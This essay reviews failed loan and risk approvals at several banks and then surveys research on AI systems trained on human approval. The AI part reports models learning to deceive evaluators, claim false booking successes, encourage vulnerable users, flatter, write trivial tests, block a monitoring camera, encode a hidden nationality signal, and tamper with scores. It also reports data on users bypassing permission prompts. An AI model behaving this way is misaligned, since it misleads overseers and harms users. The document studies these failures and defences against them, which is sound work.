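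The investment banks that bought the loans could reject individual loans or return those that went bad early. But Frankel found that while house prices kept rising, the final investors did not mind exceptions in the pool, so nobody along the chain gained much by checking a broker's excuse. California's state regulator reportedly had 25 examiners for 4,800 lenders.

The closing of one department does not fully explain New Century's collapse. Frankel points out that Missal found no change over time in how the company did business, although the quality of new subprime loans was visibly deteriorating across the market. New Century may have been ignoring its critics all along and failed only when house prices no longer masked the results.

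### Countrywide removes its underwriters

At Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, underwriters had to approve each loan before the company paid it out. In 2007 the market for subprime loans collapsed, and Countrywide's subprime division switched to making safer loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it wanted to make them quickly.

In *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee*, Bharara, Armand and colleagues (2015) give the US government's account of what followed. They wrote the brief to persuade the judges to uphold the government's court victory against Bank of America, which had taken over Countrywide.

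Under the old procedure, a clerk typed the borrower's details into Countrywide's software. If the software accepted the loan, an underwriter checked the details and made sure the borrower had met any conditions. In August 2007 the division introduced the "High Speed Swim Lane", or "Hustle", and one of its guiding principles was "Loans Move Forward, Never Backward." If the software accepted a loan, the clerk could now check the details she had entered herself and clear the loan for payment.

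Loans still formally required approval, but the side proposing them now controlled it. The clerks reported to the operations department, headed by Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer. Each had a target of thirty loans a month, with bonuses for speed and volume. Mairone had also suspended the rule that cut clerks' pay for poor-quality loans. These incentives resembled the volume scheme in the Indian experiment, but the Indian loan officers were experienced and had not typed in the facts themselves. Many of the clerks had not finished basic underwriter training.

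The division had tried something similar before, in another group that Mairone led. Clerks there had quotas and could clear loans, and managers sometimes would not let them go home in the evening until they had approved one. Employees complained that this drove some clerks to mark conditions as met when they weren't.

Several people objected to the Hustle. Edward O'Donnell, an executive in the division, passed on employees' worries that the company would "just fund everything and worry about it later". Mairone replied that it "sounds like it may work". Early quality reports rated more than 40 percent of the trial loans as high risk, and the division extended the procedure to riskier kinds of loans.

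At the end of November, with sales behind plan, Mairone ordered that quality reports go only to her. Clerks would no longer learn of their errors or have to fill in the checklist that guided them through an underwriter's tasks. The division's president and chief credit officer approved these changes. The credit officer had recently asked the quality staff to help fix the problems, and the president had answered that if the division missed its volume targets, it wouldn't need to worry about quality staff.

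In March 2008 the division's president complained that his staff weren't fighting hard enough against the findings of Countrywide's central quality reviewers. The division then offered employees incentives to get loans rated "severely unsatisfactory" reclassified. By then, the company was rewarding some staff for approving loans and others for disputing evidence that the loans were bad. Countrywide ended the Hustle that May.

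Reviews of loans before payment found defects in more than 90 percent. Management dismissed these as trivial matters of process, such as paperwork, and a missing form does not mean the borrower cannot repay. Later reviews counted only serious defects and found them in about 30 percent of the division's loans in early 2008, more than twice the rate in other divisions. An expert for the government examined a random sample of Hustle loans and judged 43 percent seriously defective. Bank of America disputed his methods and argued that Countrywide's final quality reports showed the loans were good.

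A good way to tell whether removing the underwriters caused the defects would be to compare Hustle loans with loans that underwriters had cleared. Bank of America tried to introduce evidence that Countrywide's other loans were about as bad, but the trial judge excluded it. Bharara and colleagues argued that a seller who lies about bad loans commits fraud even if his other loans are equally bad. That may be right as law, but it left the comparison untested. The division that used the Hustle had a higher defect rate than other divisions, which suggests the Hustle was a cause, but it had only just moved out of subprime lending and might have had more defects anyway.

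The jury found fraud in 2013, and the judge set a penalty of $1.27 billion the following year. An appeals court reversed the penalty in May 2016. FindLaw's *US x rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2016) summarises the ruling as finding the proof at trial insufficient as a matter of law. Countrywide had promised in its contracts to sell sound loans, and breaking that promise would be fraud only if Countrywide had made it dishonestly. Davis Polk's *2d Cir. Reverses 1.3B Penalty Finding That Countrywide Did Not Defraud Government* (2016) explains that the government had not proved an intent to defraud when Countrywide entered those contracts.

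Because of the reversal, the Hustle is not a proven fraud, but the appeals court did not find that the loans were good or that the underwriters had kept their role. Colleagues at Countrywide may have believed in the scheme. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Bad Hustle* (2016) quotes one of the company's vice presidents, who remembered a lot of excitement at the launch and said "it was fun".

### Credit Suisse and Goldman Sachs

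At Credit Suisse, the approvers kept their jobs and their powers but did not use those powers in time. Archegos, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, used the bank's money to place very large bets on the shares of a few companies. The desk that served Archegos wanted to keep it as a client, though the desk earned only about $16 million from it in 2020. Risk managers saw that Archegos was exceeding its limits, and they could press for more collateral or smaller positions.

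The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for Credit Suisse's board and published its findings in July 2021. The desk and the risk managers discussed stricter terms for Archegos for months. When the desk finally proposed them, Archegos put off discussing them, and the bank let it keep trading in the meantime. In March 2021 the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Paul, Weiss found no fraud by the bank's employees.

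Archegos could keep trading until somebody refused, so every postponed meeting was in effect an approval, and nobody had to overrule the risk managers. Delay has the opposite effect with a mortgage, because the borrower gets no money until the risk manager agrees. An organisation can decide in advance what happens if the approver hasn't answered. A proposer who benefits from silence has little reason to press for an answer.

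Goldman Sachs's compliance staff refused more than once to accept Jho Low, a Malaysian financier, as a private client, partly because they could not establish where his money came from. Low then worked behind the scenes with two Goldman bankers, Tim Leissner and Roger Ng, to win business from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. In 2012 and 2013 Goldman earned about $600 million by arranging three bond issues that raised $6.5 billion for the fund.

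The committees that reviewed the bond issues knew that Low's involvement would be a serious warning sign. They asked Leissner, who denied that Low had a role, and they accepted his answer despite other grounds for suspicion. According to US prosecutors, Low and his associates stole billions of dollars from the fund and paid more than $1 billion in bribes. In a 2020 settlement with the US Justice Department, Goldman admitted that its control staff had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether Low was involved, and it agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion to authorities in several countries.

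Compliance had blocked Low as a client, so he and the bankers got around this by bringing him into a transaction where his name did not appear. The second group of reviewers had the authority to stop the deal and asked the right question, but they asked a man who stood to gain from a false answer when they could have searched the bankers' e-mails.

### Vetoes that hold leave few traces

Inquiries choose their cases by how they ended. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009, and the commission published *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* in 2011. According to its *Work of the Commission*, the commission had instructions to examine major institutions that had failed, or would have failed without exceptional government help. A lender whose risk managers had kept it out of trouble was much less likely to get the same attention.

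This makes it hard to estimate how much harm comes from overruling an approver. Suppose that 10 out of 100 lenders fail, and an inquiry finds that 9 of the 10 had ignored their quality staff. If 30 of the 100 lenders ignored their staff, 30 percent of those failed, compared with 1 of the 70 that listened, and ignoring the staff would look very dangerous. If 90 ignored their staff, the failure rate was 10 percent in both groups, and ignoring the staff made no difference. The inquiry would have to examine the surviving lenders to tell which case is true, because its finding of 9 out of 10 fits both.

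Hindsight adds to the difficulty. After a collapse, investigators look for a memo that predicted it, and in a large company they will usually find one. They rarely look for memos that predicted disasters that never happened. A manager who ignored ten warnings, nine of them wrong, looks reckless if investigators read only the correct one.

Darcy Parmer, who looked for fraud at Wells Fargo, told the commission that the bank funded at least half of the loans she flagged, over her objections. By her account, it may have turned down as many as half. Those refusals would help us understand when a bank listens to someone in her position, but the commission's chapter does not examine them.

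Interviews with approvers can recover a few of the missing cases. In one of Rittenberg and Miller's follow-up studies, the IT director at a large US retailer did not want the head of internal audit to release her report on serious technical control problems unless she deleted some of its main findings. She kept them in, and credited her confidence in the quality of the audit work, which had left him little to dispute. Other heads of audit said that talking with the executive had resolved the matter, particularly when the two already knew each other and the auditor could explain why the company needed an accurate report.

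These are the auditors' own accounts, and an auditor who talked a problem through may have conceded more than she realised. Organisations could test this better by recording every refusal, who asked for it to be reconsidered, and what happened next. A bank could then compare the refusals that stood with those that were overturned, and researchers could read the records without waiting for a bankruptcy.

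## AI systems trained on human approval

When Goldman Sachs's reviewers asked Tim Leissner whether Jho Low had a role in the bond deals, he falsely said no, and the deals went ahead. An AI system trained on human approval can also learn to give its reviewers false answers, without anyone having planned it. Training makes behaviour that earns approval more common, and a false report sometimes earns more approval than a true one.

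### Control incentives

Take an assistant that books flights. The person who rates it sees its messages but not the booking software behind them. Her approval comes about through a chain of causes:

action → approver's belief → approval → reward

The assistant's message is the action. The message affects what she believes about the booking, her belief determines whether she approves, and her approval becomes the reward. The assistant's work also affects whether she really has a ticket, but the ticket affects the reward only if she finds out whether she has it before she rates the assistant.

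In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams of this kind to work out which variables a system would gain from influencing. A system has a control incentive over a variable if being able to set that variable would raise its score. Such an incentive can exist only if a path of arrows leads from the system's action, through the variable, to its reward. The approver's belief lies on such a path. In one of the paper's examples, a program chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The designers want it to match posts to each reader's interests, but posts also change readers' opinions, and a reader with more extreme opinions may click more predictably.

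Suppose a booking has failed, and people approve 30 percent of messages that admit this and 90 percent of messages that claim success. If the system starts out producing both kinds of message at random, the false ones receive three times as much reward on average, so the training algorithm makes them more common. This would happen even if the system had no understanding of what a lie is. A loan officer who presses a risk manager has to consider the time it takes and the risk of a complaint, but a false message has no downside for the system unless the rater catches it.

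*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a system's intention, meaning its reasons for choosing its behaviour, from a control incentive, which depends only on whether the best-scoring behaviour would benefit from control over a given variable. A developer who became convinced that her system did not intend to mislead anyone would therefore still have to deal with the incentive.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

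*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training rewards when the evaluator sees only some of what happened. In its main example, an assistant installs software. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it to where nobody will see it. An evaluator who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure.

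Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to her, a hidden failure −6 (because she will run into it later), and an untouched computer 0. If she thinks a blank screen is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or an untouched computer, she values it at −3. That is better than −5, so training rewards hiding the error, even though this leaves her worse off. Training would stop rewarding it only if she thought that more than five in six blank screens concealed a failure.

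In general, training on a human evaluator's feedback raises the apparent value of the work, given what she saw, rather than its actual value. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting system falls short of the best possible one, it must make its work look better than it is, give up some of the work's actual value to make a good impression, or both. They call the first behavior deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. An example of overjustification is filling the log with detail that nobody needs, which a system might do if its evaluator became very suspicious of blank screens.

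The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion knows exactly how the prosecutor's test works, but this evaluator doesn't know how the system behaves. If she knew this and reasoned perfectly, the gap between apparent and real performance would disappear on average. Developers could also try to correct for what she can't see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers what she wants, but that in other realistic cases her feedback fits several quite different goals.

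### People who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program and could run tests on it.

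For the questions, the reward came from a second model trained on human judgements. One version used ratings of arguments about similar passages. Another used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests.

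| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

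The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. They earned $3 for a correct judgement of a question and $1.50 for a mistaken one, so they also had a reason to be accurate. Like the branch managers at the US bank with volume pay, they were accountable for their decisions but depended on the proposer for much of their information.

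The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. One supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs the models wrote became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one comparison, the trained model's wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58 percent, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

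When Wen and colleagues trained on real correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The training method was the same, which suggests that the reward caused the difference. The programming result is less direct evidence because the training didn't use human approval. But results on the two easiest tests correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with an afternoon for each program might have caught many more errors.

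### Users who are easier to influence

Developers can also train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with other language models playing the users. In one setting, users asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. The users tended to give bad ratings to messages that mentioned the error.

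Within a few rounds of training, the model largely stopped mentioning the error. Instead, it told users that the booking had succeeded, kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong, or suggested that they reconsider the trip, for instance because of the weather in New York.

In conversations modelled on therapy, simulated users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. When only 2 percent of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the rest proper advice. It identified them by cues in their background. These usually suggested that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the same thing happened without such explicit hints. A developer who sampled conversations at random would mostly see good advice, and the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

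Two remedies had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

It is hard to know how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that the therapy result requires only a small minority of users to reward bad advice. They also note that a model trained on the judgements of paid raters usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Keeping the approver's identity and history from the system may therefore limit what it can learn to exploit.

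The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. This resembles the self-deception that Cole and colleagues suspected in loan officers paid by loan volume, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The control incentive is the same in either case.

### Agreeing with the approver

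A system can also gain approval by repeating what the approver already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model often agreed with them before training, and after training on their ratings it agreed even with extreme views. Approval training can therefore increase sycophancy, but in 2024 it was still unclear how much of the sycophancy in ordinary models came from feedback and how much came from their initial training text.

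In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it endorsed obviously false claims. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, attributes the problem to training that pushed too hard for agreement. Jittham also asked whether the repeated feedback that AI agents receive makes sycophancy worse. In the test, six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine.

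The models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15.5 to 34 percent when the user said the answer was wrong and asserted the opposite. Average accuracy dropped from 60.4 percent without any follow-up to 54.2 percent.

Jittham takes the drop as proof that the models gave up correct answers to please the user, but the user contradicted every answer, including the wrong ones. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and reverses a quarter of its answers at random will lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy, close to the 6.3 Jittham reports. Jittham also counts three times as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which would suggest something worse than random reversal. But those counts imply a drop of about 13 points, which is hard to reconcile with the measured 6.3.

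The safest conclusion is that these models often changed their answers when questioned, whether or not they had been right. The study did not vary how the models were trained, and judging hotel reviews is very different from the work of an agent with tools. All six models are also older than the leading models of 2026. Still, an approver who questions such a system about its proposal should be careful with the reply, because a changed answer may reflect only her doubt.

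### Rewarding one step at a time

A system that takes many actions can use the early ones to make later approval easier to get. In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), a paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring highly through behaviour the designers did not want, and the multi-step kind takes at least two steps to get the high score.

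Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose the action at step i that leads to the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ·r_T

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Because the sum includes later rewards, an action can increase the total by changing how the approver, or a tool she relies on, will score the next action.

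MONA replaces this with

Iᵢ + Aᵢ

where I is the immediate reward and A is approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, or myopic, because it counts nothing after the present step. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only where the overseer sees the point of an action and rewards it.

Suppose a system first writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. A rater checks only that the tests are correct, so thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9. The program then scores 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. With no discounting (γ = 1), the total reward is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step using only the rater's score, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't push the system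 towards trivial tests. If the rater noticed and valued thoroughness, MONA would favour thorough tests.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper puts this in terms of control incentives. When a MONA system takes the action aᵢ, it has a control incentive over the state sᵢ that the action leads to, the immediate reward Iᵢ and the approval Aᵢ, but over no later state or reward. An ordinarily trained system has one over every state and reward from step i to the end. The proof applies the path test. Under ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to each later reward:

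aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Under MONA, the later rewards do not count towards the score for aᵢ, so none of the paths that matter pass through later states.

A MONA system still scores higher for its current action if its description makes a poor idea look good, and Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method doesn't solve this. It also doesn't prevent sycophancy in a single reply. In the test-writing example, the system could still write the expected answer to each test into the program, because that takes only one step.

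How much this leaves unsolved depends on the size of each step. If the overseer approves one command at a time, preparing a later approval takes several steps, and MONA removes the incentive for it. If she approves a month of work as a single action, the system can deceive her at length within one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They also warn that asking the system to explain each action before she scores it can make it easier to mislead her.

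Even the result about future approvals concerns incentives rather than behaviour. A myopically trained system might still carry out a two-step trick because the first step happens to look good on its own, or it might retain bad behaviour from earlier training.

### Tests that everything passes

Farquhar and colleagues ran the test-writing task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, using 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, and a second copy of Gemini scored them for validity and correctness. The first copy then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of those tests the program passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

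After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write weak tests that its own programs could pass. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. The copy of Gemini that scored the tests rated each one only on whether it was valid and correct, so the scores didn't reflect that the ten together checked almost nothing. Later in training, the model wrote programs that always returned the same fixed value. The model trained with MONA used Python's sorting function. Across ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse results on high-quality tests that the model had not written.

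### A blocked camera

The camera experiment takes place on a four-by-four grid, where the system is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An episode lasts at most 50 moves. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. If the system first blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. Doing the job properly in 6 moves would earn 0.94, while blocking the camera and using 15 moves would earn 1.85.

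In the training data that Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary training ended with the system cheating in 91.5 percent of cases and doing the job as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it cheated in none and did the job as intended in 99.9 percent. The researchers also applied MONA to a system that already cheated every time, and it stopped cheating, so MONA does not work only by keeping a system from discovering how to cheat.

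The researchers then varied how many future steps counted in training, and cheating became more common as the number increased. When they added random errors to the approval scores, a system trained on one step did the job less reliably and needed more steps to perform well. At some levels of error, they could still find a number of steps that gave good performance without cheating, but a developer facing a real task wouldn't know that number in advance.

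The approval in this experiment was unusually good. The researchers calculated it from a program that already did the job perfectly, so the overseer in effect knew the right answer at every step.

### What the restriction costs

A system trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value its overseer doesn't see. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated that move poorly, and MONA would then have trained the system not to play it.

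How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval comes from an expert's own estimates of how well she would do after each action, the system does at least as well as she does. MONA reduces performance without any benefit when the measured reward is exactly what people want, as it is in Go. If the reward is easy to manipulate, a system trained with MONA can score lower on that reward but do better work, as in the test-writing experiment.

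Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward, and expected this to become harder as systems improved.

### When approval depends on outcomes

In a third experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected, while the applicant's income and expenses indicated the right answer only 70 percent of the time. Each right decision scored 1 and each wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

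The ordinarily trained model scored higher than that. Its summaries did not mention nationality, but they described the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not change its decisions.

The researchers then changed how MONA's approval worked. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval score instead of judging the summary itself. The hidden signal returned because summaries that passed it to the second model now earned more approval, even though the training still counted only one step. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has to rest on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

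The paper ranks ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, which also restricts the system most, the overseer asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. In the next, she predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without watching it do so. According to the paper, this will probably be the right choice in many cases. In the least safe, she lets the system finish the task and scores the result, which recreates ordinary training.

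A middle option is to ask better forecasters, for example through a prediction market, where people bet on how well an action will turn out. But traders might notice that doubtful wording about English applicants leads to higher scores. They would bet accordingly, and the overseer would reward the trick without knowing it existed.

In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully once their pay depended on accuracy. But if an AI overseer earns a bonus for accurately predicting a score that the system can manipulate, the bonus encourages her to approve the manipulation. The Gujarat back-checks avoided this problem because someone else repeated the auditors' measurements.

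The advice also conflicts with a proposed remedy for sycophancy. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Liang and others, who suggest showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. A rater who sees that a flattering answer led to a bad outcome is less likely to reward it. Seeing consequences can keep her from being misled about the present answer, but it can also reward the system for arranging consequences that look good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep consequences out of the approval and address sycophancy in other ways, such as better tools for raters, though they haven't shown that those tools would be enough.

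### An approver that learns from examples

Most real overseers will make mistakes, and many will be other AI models. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera experiment with approval that a program learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of cheating, and the difference between the two was the reward.

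In the best run with this approver, the system never cheated, but it did the job properly in only 11.9 percent of cases. Heath's training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. A system that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block the camera first, so it may have failed to cheat only because it had learned very little. Longer training might produce a competent, honest system or bring the cheating back. Most of the results also come from single runs.

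Heath also confirmed the original contrast between 91.5 percent and zero, but used data that Google DeepMind had released rather than new training runs. This checks the published figures but does not test whether the result would recur. The learned approver's examples also included cheating that somebody had already identified, which is a limitation because MONA's main attraction was that the overseer would not need to recognise cheating.

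### Feedback on an action the system did not take

An older DeepMind method deals with systems that interfere with their own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the system pick two actions independently at each step. It carries out one and asks the approver about the other. Training uses her answer only to adjust how often the system chooses the action she was asked about.

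Suppose a system can either gather apples or push a block. The approver scores gathering 1 and pushing 0, but pushing the block adds 10 to whatever score the system receives. At first the system does each half of the time. If the feedback is about the action it took, gathering earns 1 and pushing earns 10, so training favours pushing. With decoupled approval, the system asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. It therefore pushes the block half of the time whichever action it asks about, which raises both scores by 5 on average. Gathering then earns 6 and pushing earns 5, so training favours gathering.

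Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which systems collected apples and could move the blocks that stored their scores. They counted tampering whenever the stored score differed from the true one by more than a set amount. In the table below, the two systems trained on approval used one family of training methods, called policy gradients, and the other two systems used another, called Q-learning:

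| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the system could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6 percent of episodes involved moving the blocks by accident. Most of the reduction in tampering came from using approval one step at a time, as MONA does. Systems trained this way no longer made detours to reach the blocks but still used them when they were nearby. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. When the systems trained on approval also used Q-learning, the tampering rate was 26 percent for ordinary approval and 12 percent for decoupled approval.

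The method relies on two strong assumptions. The approver must judge actions accurately, which she did in the game because her answers came from a network trained on the true score. And any interference must raise the scores of all actions equally. The second assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the approver's opinion of those same actions, such as a message that persuades her to trust messages of that kind. Decoupled approval can therefore stop a system from gaining by altering the scoreboard, but not from gaining by persuading her to approve a bad action.

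It also requires her to judge something that never happened, so she has to imagine the consequences. Uesato and colleagues describe a simpler scheme with a similar benefit, in which a person scores each proposed action before the system carries it out, so the action can't interfere with its own score. They considered this impractical for training because it would need a person at every step, but permission prompts work this way. They share the weakness, since the person scores a description of the action, and the system may have written that description.

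## Human approval of AI agents in use

A permission prompt helps only if the person answering reads it. Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to the prompts in Claude Code and on how often they notice a dangerous one.

### What users refuse

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but they reject more often when it shows them a plan before it starts work. They reject 39 percent of plans, according to Anthropic, which is 13 times the rejection rate for individual commands.

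Part of this gap probably reflects preference rather than caution. Users have opinions about the choices in a plan, such as whether to patch a function or rewrite it, and rejecting the plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different one. Few have opinions about running a command like "npm test". But plans may also get more careful review, because they come at a natural pause and in plain language, while the prompts interrupt a programmer dozens or hundreds of times a day.

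Someone who reads the plan carefully and then approves every command relies on the agent to do what the plan says. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's actions. A plan to tidy up a project may not mention that the agent will delete a shared folder.

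Many users also write standing rules that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had such a rule, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are harmless, such as one that allows only a program for tidying the layout of code. But 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Almost half of active users had therefore given up control over shell commands if these are percentages of all active users, or about a quarter if they are percentages of users with a rule.

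62 percent of users had also at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. In this form of bypass, the approvers themselves remove the approval step. At Berg's bank, by contrast, a loan officer could not decide that his applications no longer needed a risk manager.

The 97 percent therefore covers only the prompts that users still see. If users mostly exempt routine commands, the commands they are still asked about should be riskier than average, which makes the figure a little more worrying. In an earlier post, Anthropic put the approval rate at 93 percent. The rate might have risen because users click more reflexively, because agents propose fewer bad commands, or because the counting method changed.

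### One dangerous command

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode.

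The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89.0 percent. The published counts are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring the human's consent as well would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Stopping six more might be worthwhile if one of them would have wiped a company's database, but somebody would also have to answer all the harmless prompts.

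The testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Some commands probably had no obvious signs of harm, which made them hard for both the testers and the reviewer to catch.

A reviewer that blocked every action would score 100 percent on this test, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic had tried an earlier version of the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and that version blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

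People also got worse as the session went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Boredom is the obvious explanation. The testers may also have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing 50 of them, which is how the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model reasons about a reliable subordinate. Unless the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who had clicked fastest all along.

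### Would people do better with their own code?

The testers had no stake in the code and might reasonably have thought that deleting files in a throwaway environment didn't matter. A programmer would presumably take more care with two years of her own work. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder than people who are alone with a deadline, and the study can't show which effect was larger.

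The testers also had to guess what a user meant by an instruction, as any reviewer other than the user does. When Anthropic tested the earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the reviewer missed 17 percent, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not said that it may overwrite the project's shared history.

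Some of those 52 cases came from sessions in which the employee had refused the action, so people sometimes catch dangerous actions in their own work. It is harder to say how often they do, because the collection leaves out any action that an employee approved and nobody noticed afterwards.

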